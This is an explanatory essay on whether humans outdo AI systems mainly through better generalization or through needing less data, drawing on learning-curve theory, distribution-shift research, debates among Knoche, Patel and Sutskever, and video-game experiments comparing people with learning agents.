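# Whether humans' real advantage over AI is how well they generalize, not how little data they need

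## Sample efficiency, generalization and distribution shift

Sample efficiency and generalization are two ways of judging a learner, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. Sample efficiency is how few examples or interactions the learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Generalization is how well it copes with cases it has not met before. People have a reputation for needing far less data than deep learning systems, which are neural networks that adjust a very large number of internal weights until their outputs fit a body of training examples. Some researchers think this advantage is small, shrinking or a product of unfair comparisons. Others reply that the important difference has always been how widely people can apply what they have learned, not how much data they need. Judging that reply requires specifying what "generalizes better" means, because the phrase has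 several meanings and a learner can do well on one and badly on another.

### Learning curves

The usual picture of sample efficiency is a learning curve, which plots a learner's error against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give the formal version. Call the source of the examples P: a probability distribution over, say, all the animal photographs that people in one country might take. The risk of a trained model is its expected error on fresh examples from P. Any single training set may be a lucky or unlucky draw, so the curve averages over all the training sets of size n that P could produce:

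$$\bar{R}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n \sim P^n}\left[R_P(A(S_n))\right]$$

Here A is the learning algorithm, S_n is a training set of n examples, A(S_n) is the resulting model, and R_P is that model's risk on P. Sample efficiency is measured by the n at which the curve falls to a chosen error level, such as 5%.

Which learner needs less data can depend on the level of performance being compared. Viering and Loog describe learning curves that cross, where one learner performs better with few examples and the other performs better with many. No single number describes how two such learners compare, so the claim that people learn from less data is incomplete without the level of performance they reach.

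It also matters that the test examples are new. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, whom Viering and Loog credit with the first learning curves, in 1885, counted how many repetitions a person needed to memorize a string of meaningless syllables, so he was testing people on the same string they had studied. In machine learning, the test examples are new, but in the standard set-up they come from the same distribution, P, as the training set.

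### Same curve on P, different errors on Q

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it is used in later. Here P is the training distribution and Q is the later one. Examples from Q that are unlike anything in training are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. A system's learning curve on P does not determine its error on Q.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate distribution shift with photographs of cows and camels. To add illustrative numbers, suppose half the photos show cows and half show camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. One classifier looks only at the background, answering "cow" for green and "camel" for beige, and scores 95%. Another looks only at the animal's shape and also scores 95%, because some photos are blurred or badly angled. Now suppose the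 pairings are reversed, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass. The background classifier drops to 5%, while the shape classifier still scores 95%, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the background.

If both learners start by guessing, at 50% error, and approach their respective rules at the same pace, their learning curves on P match at every n, not just at the end. On Q, as the number of training photos grows, the shape learner's error falls from 50% to 5%, while the background learner's rises from 50% to 95%.

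The background in this example is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not after conditions change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two situations in which a learner might come to rely on a shortcut. In the first, the shortcut is the more accurate cue on P. If shape were only 90% reliable and background 95%, and the two cues erred independently, the most accurate rule on P would follow the background whenever they disagreed, so a learner that minimizes training error would learn the shortcut. In the second, which the paper calls underspecification, several rules do equally well on P, as in the 95-95 case, and the data give no reason to prefer any of them. Which rule the network learns then depends on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set its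 initial weights.

Models trained on the same data can generalize very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On familiar test sentences, the copies' accuracies ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On sentences that swap subject and object (if the doctor visited the lawyer, did the lawyer visit the doctor?), they ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a starker split in small language models. The training text fitted two rules of English syntax, one based on the hierarchical structure of the sentence and one on the order of the words. Across 80 random seeds, with some mixtures of training data, the models' scores clustered near 100% or near 0% on sentences that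 distinguished the two rules.

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that variation between sets of photos could lead a learner to rely on shape. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photos and 90% in another's, the link between cow and grass changes while the link between cow and cow-shape stays the same, so a learner that compares the two sets can discount the grass. The common practice of shuffling all the photos together discards that information. People get much of this kind of variation in ordinary life. They see an object from different angles and handle it in different tasks, as Thalmann and Schulz (2025) note in a review of human and machine generalization, and this makes it hard to equate a person's experience with a network's, photo for photo.

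How much a shortcut hurts accuracy depends on the test distribution Q. The background classifier's accuracy equals the share of animals standing on their usual ground, so it is 5% after a full reversal but 80% after a mild drift. Relying on such cues can also help. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) discuss findings that models often do better under shift when they use every available cue, not only the causal ones. They trace this to hidden confounding, meaning unmeasured factors that affect both the cues and the answer and change between settings. A claim that one learner generalizes better than another therefore needs to specify the shift.

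It also needs a fair baseline. A model that improves on P usually improves on Q as well, so a higher score on Q may only mean that the model is better overall. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares models at equal accuracy on P. Of two such models, the one that needed fewer examples is more sample-efficient, and the one with the higher score on Q is more robust. Generalization quality is a stricter measure of how well a learner performs on shifted or new tasks, with its training data and its performance on familiar tasks held fixed. Two networks can meet that condition, but a person and a network almost never can, because nobody can give them the same training data. This causes most of the difficulty in comparing them.

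### Four abilities that share a name

Few-example learning is the left-hand end of the learning curve, where training data are scarce. For example, a learner might see one photo of an okapi and then have to pick out other okapis in similar photos. This task involves no distribution shift.

Robustness to shift keeps the task and changes the inputs. The question is still "cow or camel?", but the cow is on a beach.

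Transfer means using what was learned on one task to do or learn another, as when a learner that can tell cows from camels needs less training to tell sheep from goats.

Compositional generalization is the ability to understand or produce new combinations of known parts. For example, a learner with this ability that has seen brown cows and white camels can recognize a white cow the first time it sees one. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes experiments that train models on some combinations of attributes and test them on others. Many researchers suspect that this ability underlies people's quick adaptation to new tasks in general. However, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of work on language, cautions that compositional generalization is hard to identify empirically, despite its clear mathematical definition.

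There is an argument that more sample-efficient models should also be more robust to distribution shift, because a learner that has seen few examples has had less chance to absorb the quirks of its training distribution. Liu and colleagues tested this idea on 14 datasets and found that it holds only in some cases. Larger versions of BERT were more sample-efficient in all three kinds of task tested. On average, though, they were more robust only in judging the sentiment of reviews, and not in answering questions or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. After training on single-sentence film reviews, larger models scored higher on reviews of that kind but no better on full-length ones, so at equal accuracy on single-sentence reviews they were less robust than smaller models. These models are tiny by present standards, and Liu and colleagues did not test models that learn from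 examples in a prompt. The experiment shows that greater sample efficiency does not always bring greater robustness, but it does not establish how often the two diverge in current systems.

People also generalize unevenly. In one experiment that Thalmann and Schulz describe, participants learned two patterns of reward separately, one rising steadily and one repeating, and then handled the sum of the two accurately on the first trial. This recombination is impressive, but people who get much better at a working-memory exercise through practice typically show no gain on a closely similar, unpractised one. Anyone who claims that humans generalize better has to say which of these results is typical.

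### What a learner brings with it

A prior is what a learner knows or assumes before it sees the task's data. In the 95-95 case, a learner that started out assuming that animals keep their shape wherever they stand would choose shape over background without further evidence. People's priors come partly from their own past and partly from evolution. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) draws on developmental psychology to list the innate ones: the assumptions that objects hold together and persist and that some of them are agents with goals, and a basic grasp of small numbers and space. He grants that psychologists have not established the exact set.

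Neural networks get most of their priors from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a very large and general dataset. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. By the time a user gives it a task, its weights already encode a lot about grammar, facts and common forms of argument.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a pretrained model's weights on a smaller set of examples. An engineer might fine-tune a general image model on a thousand labelled photos of livestock. As *Contextures* (2025) points out, the data a model encounters in use always differ from its pretraining data, and fine-tuning on the new distribution is the common remedy. It often works, but the model's score on the new distribution then no longer measures how well its earlier learning generalized.

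In in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model adapts to them for that exchange without changing its weights. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats this as generalization to new tasks, with the same limitation as for photos: a model may handle tasks that lie between those it trained on but fail on tasks outside their range.

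It is hard to count how many examples a learner has used. If a model picks up a new format from five examples in a prompt, we could count only those five or add all of its pretraining data. A person who does the same also draws on experience since childhood, and arguably on the evolutionary history that shaped the brain. Thalmann and Schulz observe that the growth of training data has made it hard to separate generalization from sheer experience, and that the problem applies to human participants as well. They recommend tasks that are new to all test-takers and span several domains, so that familiarity with one domain has little effect on the results.

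### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, proposed a definition of intelligence that accounts for these complications. He began by arguing that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge can get a system to any level of skill at a fixed task. Playing chess well is evidence that a person can learn, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a program's play is evidence only of its skill at chess.

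Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to the learner's priors, its experience and the difficulty of the generalization involved. In schematic form, each task contributes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

and intelligence is the average of these contributions, weighted by the value that the evaluator places on each task. The expectation runs over the different courses of training that the learner might go through.

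Chollet measures three of the four terms by the length of computer programs. Priors are the share of the test solution (the shortest program that solves the task at test time) that the learner already supplies before training. Experience is the relevant, new information that the learner gains from training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the test solution that remains to be written, given the learner's initial state and the shortest program that performs best in training. Suppose every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand. The shortest program that fits those photos is a rule about color. If the test photos keep the same pairing, the rule still works and the difficulty is zero. If they reverse every pairing, the rule only needs its answers swapped, so the difficulty is still low. The difficulty is high if the test photos show each animal equally often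 on grass and on sand, because color then carries no information about the animal. A solution has to recognize shapes, and the color rule is almost no help with that. For a learner with no relevant priors, the difficulty is then close to one.

The fraction in Chollet's definition combines data and generalization into a single score. A learner can raise its score by using less experience, which shrinks the denominator, or by succeeding at tasks whose tests differ more from their training, which enlarges the numerator. A human lead could therefore come from either advantage, and the score alone would not be enough to distinguish them.

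Chollet also ranks generalization by how far it extends. Local generalization means handling new examples from a known distribution, like fresh photos from P. Broad generalization means handling a whole category of situations that the designers could not foresee. His example is a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he thought only living creatures had reached this level.

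Chollet did not offer this as the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, includes the doubt that efficient learning covers everything people mean by the word, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Chollet's workable substitute was ARC, a set of visual puzzles that draw only on the innate priors he had listed and give the solver just a few examples of each rule.

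## The claim that humans generalize better, not just from less data

The claim that people's real advantage lies in generalization depends on four premises:

1. People reach a given level of performance with far fewer examples than deep learning systems need.
2. Evolved priors and earlier experience do not account for all of this difference.
3. People also cope better with new situations than systems that match them on familiar ones.
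4. Coping with new situations is a separate ability, which a system could lack even if it learned from as few examples as people do.

If all four premises are true, people would still have an advantage even if AI systems learned from as little data as people do. Most of the published dispute is about the second premise, but the conclusion depends on the last two. Someone who thinks the data gap comes from unfair comparisons can still accept that people generalize better.

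### The case that the gap is small

Language models train on far more language than people encounter. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month. At that rate, a five-year-old has heard 60 million words, and a 20-year-old who reads a lot has encountered perhaps 400 million. Some children hear only a tenth as much and can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. The largest corpora behind open language models now hold about 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a hundred thousand times the 20-year-old's total. Frank cautions that testing may exaggerate the contrast between children and models, since researchers give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with a lot of support.

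Samuel Knoche argues in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, that most of the gap in sample efficiency between humans and neural networks disappears on inspection. Much of it, he says, comes from comparing a person who already knows about objects, causes and words with a network that starts from random weights. A learner driver, for instance, has had nearly two decades of pretraining. Networks that start with rich representations can learn quickly too. A language model will often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example.

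He also argues that children take in far more data than word counts suggest. Each optic nerve has about a million fibers, and each fiber carries roughly 10 bits per second, a figure that comes from guinea-pig retinas. The second eye sees mostly the same scene, so Knoche adds only a fifth for it. A child has been awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of twelve. Dividing the child's visual data by the information in a 40-trillion-token corpus, at about 4 bits per token, gives

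$$\frac{10^6 \times 10 \times 1.2 \times (2 \times 10^8)}{(4 \times 10^{13}) \times 4} = \frac{2.4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}}{1.6 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bits}} = 15$$

So through vision alone, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the model. Deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun earlier estimated the ratio at about 57 for a four-year-old, using a smaller corpus and assuming each optic nerve fiber carries 80 bits per second.

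Knoche also attributes humans' data efficiency partly to brain size. Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given error, and the brain has around 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times the rumored number of weights in one of the largest current models. This comparison treats one synapse as one weight, which Knoche admits is highly uncertain. A short life limits how much data a person can learn from, which would favor a larger brain, while developers with plenty of text have had reason to train smaller models on more data.

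His remaining explanation is that the brain probably learns with a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of one's own actions. A learner with a good world model can practice in imagination. Dreamer 4, an agent from 2025, learned to mine diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practicing inside a model it had built from 2,500 hours of recorded play. Language models have nothing equivalent in their later training, which relies on grading answers they have produced.

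Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied in the comments, doubts that imagined practice belongs in a comparison with people. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's board-game program, played 40 million games against itself. Byrnes argues that the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns even if it had needed only 100 games with a real simulator and could have imagined the rest. A person who plays chess in her head has mostly stopped attending to the world, so her imagined games replace real experience rather than adding to it.

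### What the senses and the genome can explain

The figure of 15 depends on how one treats repetition. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) objects that raw sensory data are extremely predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen, and that an image reduces to the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that everything a child senses before adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, roughly a hundred to a few thousand times less than 40 trillion. Knoche's own figure does not adjust for the repetition of similar scenes over days and years.

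People who lack a sense provide a test that doesn't depend on how images are converted into tokens. Byrnes estimates, from memory, that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data. Based on that estimate and Knoche's total, a child born blind would receive less than 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by the age of twelve, about a seventh of the information in the text corpus. A deafblind child would receive even less. Yet Byrnes and Patel both observe that such people are as generally intelligent as anyone else, except on tasks that require the missing sense.

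Neither Patel nor Gwern cites a study, and Gwern makes the weaker claim that deaf and blind people's fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, "often remains normal", but that they do much worse at language tasks. Patel also says that deaf people who sign take in far less language than hearing people, which is doubtful for a child who grows up among signers, since signing is language too. Still, if the general picture is right, the amount of sensory data people take in can't explain why they are capable learners.

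The kind of data might matter more than the amount. A blind child can learn about objects by handling them, and Frank suggests that children benefit from conversations in which adults simplify their speech and respond to what the child does. Gwern is skeptical that children choose their experiences well. His mother says that as a child he spent weeks running the character in the family's first Mario game into the first pit because he liked the sound effects.

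Evolution is the other possible source of the human lead. Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a pretrained model. Its 3 billion base pairs carry two bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which allows a byte for each pair), while the largest models take up terabytes. The brain has 150 trillion synapses, so the genome has only one bit for every 25,000 of them, and evolution cannot have set each connection individually. Patel thinks evolution found something closer to a good training procedure, including the goals that drive learning, and that people acquire the rest during their lives.

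But even a small prior can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Engineers can write, in a few lines of code, the assumption that a visual pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image, so a network doesn't have to learn to detect an edge separately at every position. In a LessWrong discussion, *Scaling hypothesis 2: are humans just more over parameterized*, one commenter proposes that evolution supplied compact biases like this, which give the brain the right structure early on. Knoche agrees that "evolution" is no explanation until someone says what the genes specify, and his candidates include innate drives such as curiosity. The genome argument rules out a large inherited store of knowledge, but not compact biases. Such a bias could improve generalization as well as speed up learning. For example, the assumption that animals keep their shape would do both for cows and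 camels.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, gave a different reason to doubt the evolutionary explanation in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever grants that evolution may have given people powerful priors for vision, hearing and movement, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those are recent, so he infers that people have a better general way of learning, not just a complicated prior. This inference is weaker than it looks, because people invented mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to use, so they fit human minds in a way that a random new domain might not. Older abilities may also have found new uses, as the commenter on compact biases suggests.

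### Skills added after pretraining

Patel makes his strongest case by granting, for the sake of argument, that pretraining is how a model catches up with evolution. A pretrained model would then already have its priors and should need little data to learn each additional skill, but developers still collect enormous amounts for each one.

Patel traces this to the way reinforcement learning works. The model attempts a task many times, a checking program or a grader picks out the good attempts, and training makes attempts like those more likely. If the model never produces a good attempt, training has nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore hire experts to write example solutions and grading criteria. Patel cites job listings from two suppliers of such data, Mercor and Surge, that seek people to convert old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. He says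 each skill takes hundreds of experts, and that a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practice once or twice.

These facts show what developers buy, which may be much more than a model needs. Patel himself notes that a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of uses, so it has little reason to economize. If 500 examples brought most of the improvement, a company might still buy 10,000 to get the rest. A better test would plot performance against the number of expert examples for a model and a person who started out similarly competent. Knoche's examples also complicate the comparison, because a model that needs thousands of examples to change its weights may be able to use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once.

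Patel's argument combines two problems. Models need many examples to learn each skill, which is poor sample efficiency, and they need new examples for each neighboring skill, which is poor transfer. If a model needed 10,000 examples to learn contract drafting but could then learn contract review with almost no more, it would be inefficient but would transfer well. The very narrow job listings suggest that models transfer poorly, although a company might also buy narrow data to make an already decent skill more reliable.

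Patel doesn't think larger networks would be enough either, since he calculates from published scaling trends that unlimited size would cut the data requirement only about tenfold. Byrnes agrees that comparing a teenager's driving practice with a robot car's mileage is unfair. But he argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could take in 18 years of varied experience and then learn to drive in 30 hours, so something is missing even with the data held equal. Knoche concedes in reply that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for training world models whose knowledge transfers, but he and Byrnes disagree about how much is missing. Knoche expects the missing ideas to resemble current methods and to need a lot of computation.

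### When generalization and sample efficiency separate

Sutskever's main complaint is that models are unreliable. He told Patel that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the same mistakes. One of his examples was a coding model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. Examples from the coding models of 2025 date quickly, but his complaint isn't only about those models.

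Patel asked why models need so much more data than people and, as a separate question, why it is so much harder to teach them what we want, regardless of the amount of data. A researcher can teach students a way of thinking by talking to them and showing them code, while a model needs a series of custom-made tasks with checkable answers. Sutskever agreed that people need less supervision and are far more robust.

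Sutskever compared models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. A second student practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel expect the second to have the better career. But this student both learns from less practice and does better later, so the comparison doesn't separate data efficiency from generalization. The student may also have more general ability, in which case the later success is little evidence of how well those 100 hours transferred.

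One could object that generalizing well and needing little data are the same property. Within the training distribution, one learning curve shows both how many examples a learner needs to reach a given error (sample efficiency) and what error it reaches with a given number of examples (generalization). Even poor performance after a distribution shift can be described as a need for more data, measured by how many extra examples the learner would need from the new distribution.

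This redescription is useful, because it shows when the properties come apart. Suppose a learner needs *n* examples to master its original task and then *m* more for each new situation, so that coping with *k* new situations takes

$$n + km$$

examples in total. Let one learner have n = 1,000 and m = 500, and another n = 100,000 and m = 5. The first is more sample-efficient on the original task and needs less data overall until there are 200 new situations. After that, the second needs less. If the situations are too varied or dangerous to practice beforehand, the first learner's low *n* is little help. Patel's complaint is that *m* stays high for AI systems even after an enormous *n*. Knoche's reply is, in effect, that *n* is high because networks start from nothing and that *m* is already falling as their representations improve.

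There is some evidence that real systems can learn from little data without generalizing well. Gwern lists comparisons in which networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people or animals do, including one between a vision network and chicks that researchers raised in virtual reality. Yet adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to mislead a network, were as effective in 2024 as a decade earlier. Even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems to predict the next word better than people can, although it is far worse at most other things. Gwern presents this combination as a puzzle and rates his own explanation of it "unlikely". The evidence is only suggestive, because the networks that learn efficiently in one study aren't the ones that fail in another. Comparing people and networks on adversarial examples is also uneven, because nobody can inspect a brain closely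 enough to design an image to mislead it in the same way.

### Where people fail to generalize

Rats generalized better than people in an experiment that Thalmann and Schulz describe. Both species learned to sort items into two categories. In one version, a single feature determined the category. In the other, the category depended on two features together, as it would if the task were to pick out boxes that are heavy for their size. With enough training, people and rats learned both versions equally well. On new items, the rats did about as well as before in both versions, but people's performance dropped substantially in the two-feature version.

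Thalmann and Schulz attribute this to a preference for simple rules. In a similar task, about a third of participants relied on a simple rule even though it clearly didn't fit the categories. People also learn straight-line relationships faster than curved ones and tend to treat a curve as a straight line. When the feature that matters changes, they struggle to stop attending to the old one. They may need thousands of examples to learn complicated relationships among many features, and critics fault neural networks for needing similar numbers.

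People's skills don't transfer very far either. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of training in working memory, video games, music, chess and games that involve exercise. Working-memory practice improved performance on other memory tasks, a more positive result than in the studies Thalmann and Schulz rely on. But the training had at most a small effect on more distant abilities, such as reasoning and language. That effect fell to zero when Sala and colleagues corrected for publication bias and counted only studies whose comparison group did some other activity.

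This weakens Sutskever's contrast, because a person who trains hard at chess gains no general ability either. Sala and colleagues add that people who excel in several fields probably do so because they started with more general ability, which fits the second programming student. However, these studies test whether practice strengthens a general capacity, not whether someone who knows what a cow is can recognize one on a beach, so they provide little evidence about robustness to shift.

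Both papers attribute successful transfer to content that the two subjects share. Analytic geometry helps with calculus, while Latin grammar doesn't, and knowing musical notes helps with both the flute and the piano. The shared content can be abstract. Seven-month-old infants who have heard syllables in an ABA pattern can recognize the pattern in syllables they have never heard. *Aligning generalization between humans and machines* (Ilievski et al., 2025) notes that cognitive scientists usually mean this sort of abstraction by "generalization", whereas AI researchers use the word differently. People may therefore have a large advantage in finding and reusing simple structure, but little or none in tasks without it.

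### What each side predicts

If Knoche is right, people's lead over AI should shrink when experimenters remove the cues that people recognize from everyday life from a task such as a video game. It should also shrink as AI systems get broader pretraining, larger networks and better world models. Pretrained models should eventually need about as few examples as people do to find the rule behind an abstract puzzle, and more of the same methods should fix their remaining failures.

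If Sutskever and Patel are right, an AI system that masters one set of puzzles, one style of opponent or one city's roads should do poorly on the next, and its developers should have to collect new data each time to fix this. Humans should also keep their lead in areas that evolution did little to prepare them for, such as the board game Go. The psychological evidence suggests that this lead should be largest where the hidden rule is simple and smallest where many features interact.

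Both views predict that a person will beat an untrained network at an unfamiliar game, and both allow for a model's score to rise after developers train it on similar tasks, so neither result favors one view over the other. The most informative tests give a well-pretrained system a new variant of something it already does well, one it hasn't been trained on.

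## Learning an unfamiliar video game

A person playing a new video game usually makes progress within minutes, while a deep learning agent may need millions of moves. If much of this lead comes from priors, as Knoche's account implies, people should lose much of it when a game stops looking like anything they know. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested this by redrawing one game in several ways while keeping the shortest route to the goal the same.

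### Hiding what people recognize

The player controls a small figure that must climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, fetch a key, and reach a door. A different group of 120 people played each version. They knew they had to use the arrow keys, but not what the goal was.

| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 |
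| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Filled space, plus a different texture for every platform and ladder | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks, plus decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these kinds of visual information hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

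In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did, because they could no longer guess that one opened the other. But a plain block still stands out from its background, so players could walk up to it and see what happened. Adding decoy blocks removed that clue too, so players no longer knew which places were worth visiting.

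Giving every platform its own texture hurt players' performance for a different reason. A player who finds that one brown patch is solid will normally treat all brown patches as solid. Without matching textures, each discovery applied to only one platform, and players were still experimenting near the top of the screen. Assuming that similar things behave similarly is a prior, but it is also how players generalize from one part of the game to the next, so the two explanations of the human lead overlap here.

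With all the visual cues hidden, people moved almost at random and took 20 minutes on average, 11 times as long as in the original game. That average probably understates the difficulty because many players quit, even though Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. These players still had some prior knowledge, such as that things fall down and that the left key moves the figure left. In separate versions with the original pictures, turning the screen sideways or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about 3 minutes. The researchers also built a version that combined hidden visuals, reversed gravity and scrambled keys. They had great trouble finishing it themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

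The full game was too hard for any learning agent the researchers could run, so they gave an agent a smaller one. The agent used reinforcement learning with a bonus for curiosity and needed about 4 million key inputs. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what players could stand on did not significantly change that number. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled it, probably because the agent's network had a built-in bias toward treating similar patterns alike.

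People finished the small game in about 3,000 inputs with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures, so the agent needed roughly 1,300 and 600 times as many, respectively. People spent 20 minutes on the large game with everything hidden, which is about 60,000 inputs at 3,000 a minute, still far below the agent's 4 million. So visual priors explain a large part of the human lead over this agent, but not all of it. The rest could come from the priors people kept, from a better way of learning or from both, and the experiment can't separate them.

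Strong priors can also mislead players. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and earned almost four times as much.

### Learning a game by simulating it

The agent from 2018 is a weak opponent by later standards. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe an agent that needs much less play because it learns a world model and plans inside it. One network compresses the screen into an internal state, *s*. A second network, *G*, takes that state and a possible action, *a*, and predicts the next state and the reward, *r*:

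$$\hat{s}_{t+1},\ \hat{r}_t = G(s_t, a_t)$$

A second network proposes actions, and a third estimates how much reward will follow from a state. Before each move, the agent samples several actions, uses *G* to predict where they lead, and repeatedly drops the less promising ones. This search tends to find a better action than the one first proposed, so training adjusts the proposing network to match the search.

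The agent also gets more out of old experience. A recording of its early, clumsy play makes a situation look less valuable than it would be to a better player. To correct this, the agent uses its model to simulate playing on from that situation with its current skill, then revises its estimate of the situation's value. Early in training, when the model is still inaccurate, the agent relies on the recorded rewards instead.

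A benchmark called Atari 100k gives an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. It converts each result to

$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

so that random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. EfficientZero V2 has a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The mean owes a lot to a few games. Breakout and Demon Attack, where the agent's result is more than 12 times the human one, contribute over a third of the total. In 11 of the 26 games, the agent does worse than the human reference.

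Some of these failures are severe. In Private Eye, the agent scores 100 points, against a human reference of 69,571. In Seaquest, it scores 1,974 against 42,055. It scores zero in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, although the original EfficientZero scored 21.8 and the human reference is 29.6. The agent probably fails at Freeway because the game gives no reward until the chicken has crossed, and an agent can't plan toward a reward it has never found.

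DreamerV3 practices on 15-step sequences imagined by its world model instead of searching before each move. It reaches a mean of 1.12 and a median of 0.49 on the same benchmark. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, learned from over a thousand times as much play as Atari 100k allows. Its success shows how much an agent can achieve in one game through imagined practice, but not how well it would do in a second game.

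### Giving an agent the right assumptions

EfficientZero V2 has to learn that a game contains objects. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) instead gave their agent, EMPA, a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, and a language for describing games. In that language, a game consists of types of objects, rules for what happens when two types touch (one might push, destroy or pick up the other) and conditions for winning and losing.

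This still leaves EMPA a lot to learn, since ten types of objects allow more than 10³⁷ different games. EMPA weighs the possible rulebooks, θ, by how well they explain the states, *s*, that followed its actions, *a*:

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\, p(\theta)$$

The last term, *p*(θ), is the same for every rulebook, so EMPA doesn't favor any particular rules in advance. Its prior knowledge is in the language and in its methods for exploring and planning. To fill gaps in its rulebook, it brings together types of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch.

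Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, all drawn as plain colored blocks. Scores reflected how many levels each player completed and how quickly. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent, DDQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games.

DDQN struggled partly because it generalized poorly. In a box-pushing game called Bait, it won the first level as fast as people did, but it needed 250,000 steps to win the first two levels and never solved the other three within a million. In another game, it won four levels and then failed the fifth because the obstacles were arranged slightly differently. EMPA and the human players had learned what the objects did, so they could plan for the new layout.

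EMPA came close to people's learning speed by starting with suitable assumptions, without a novel theory of learning. This supports the view that priors account for much of people's speed. But EMPA's assumptions fit the test unusually well, because the designers wrote the games in the same language that EMPA uses to describe them. People learn these games with assumptions that nobody wrote for them. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether EMPA's approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

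### Games that people buy

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in 2026 that AI still lacks this flexibility. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they say that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it hasn't seen, and that an agent that plays a game better than any person can fail after small changes to the game's design. They propose a harder test, in which an AI system would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store without training on them first, in about the time a person would need. The article also mentions SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that can play some 3D games it didn't train on, but Togelius and his colleagues think such agents still need to improve a lot.

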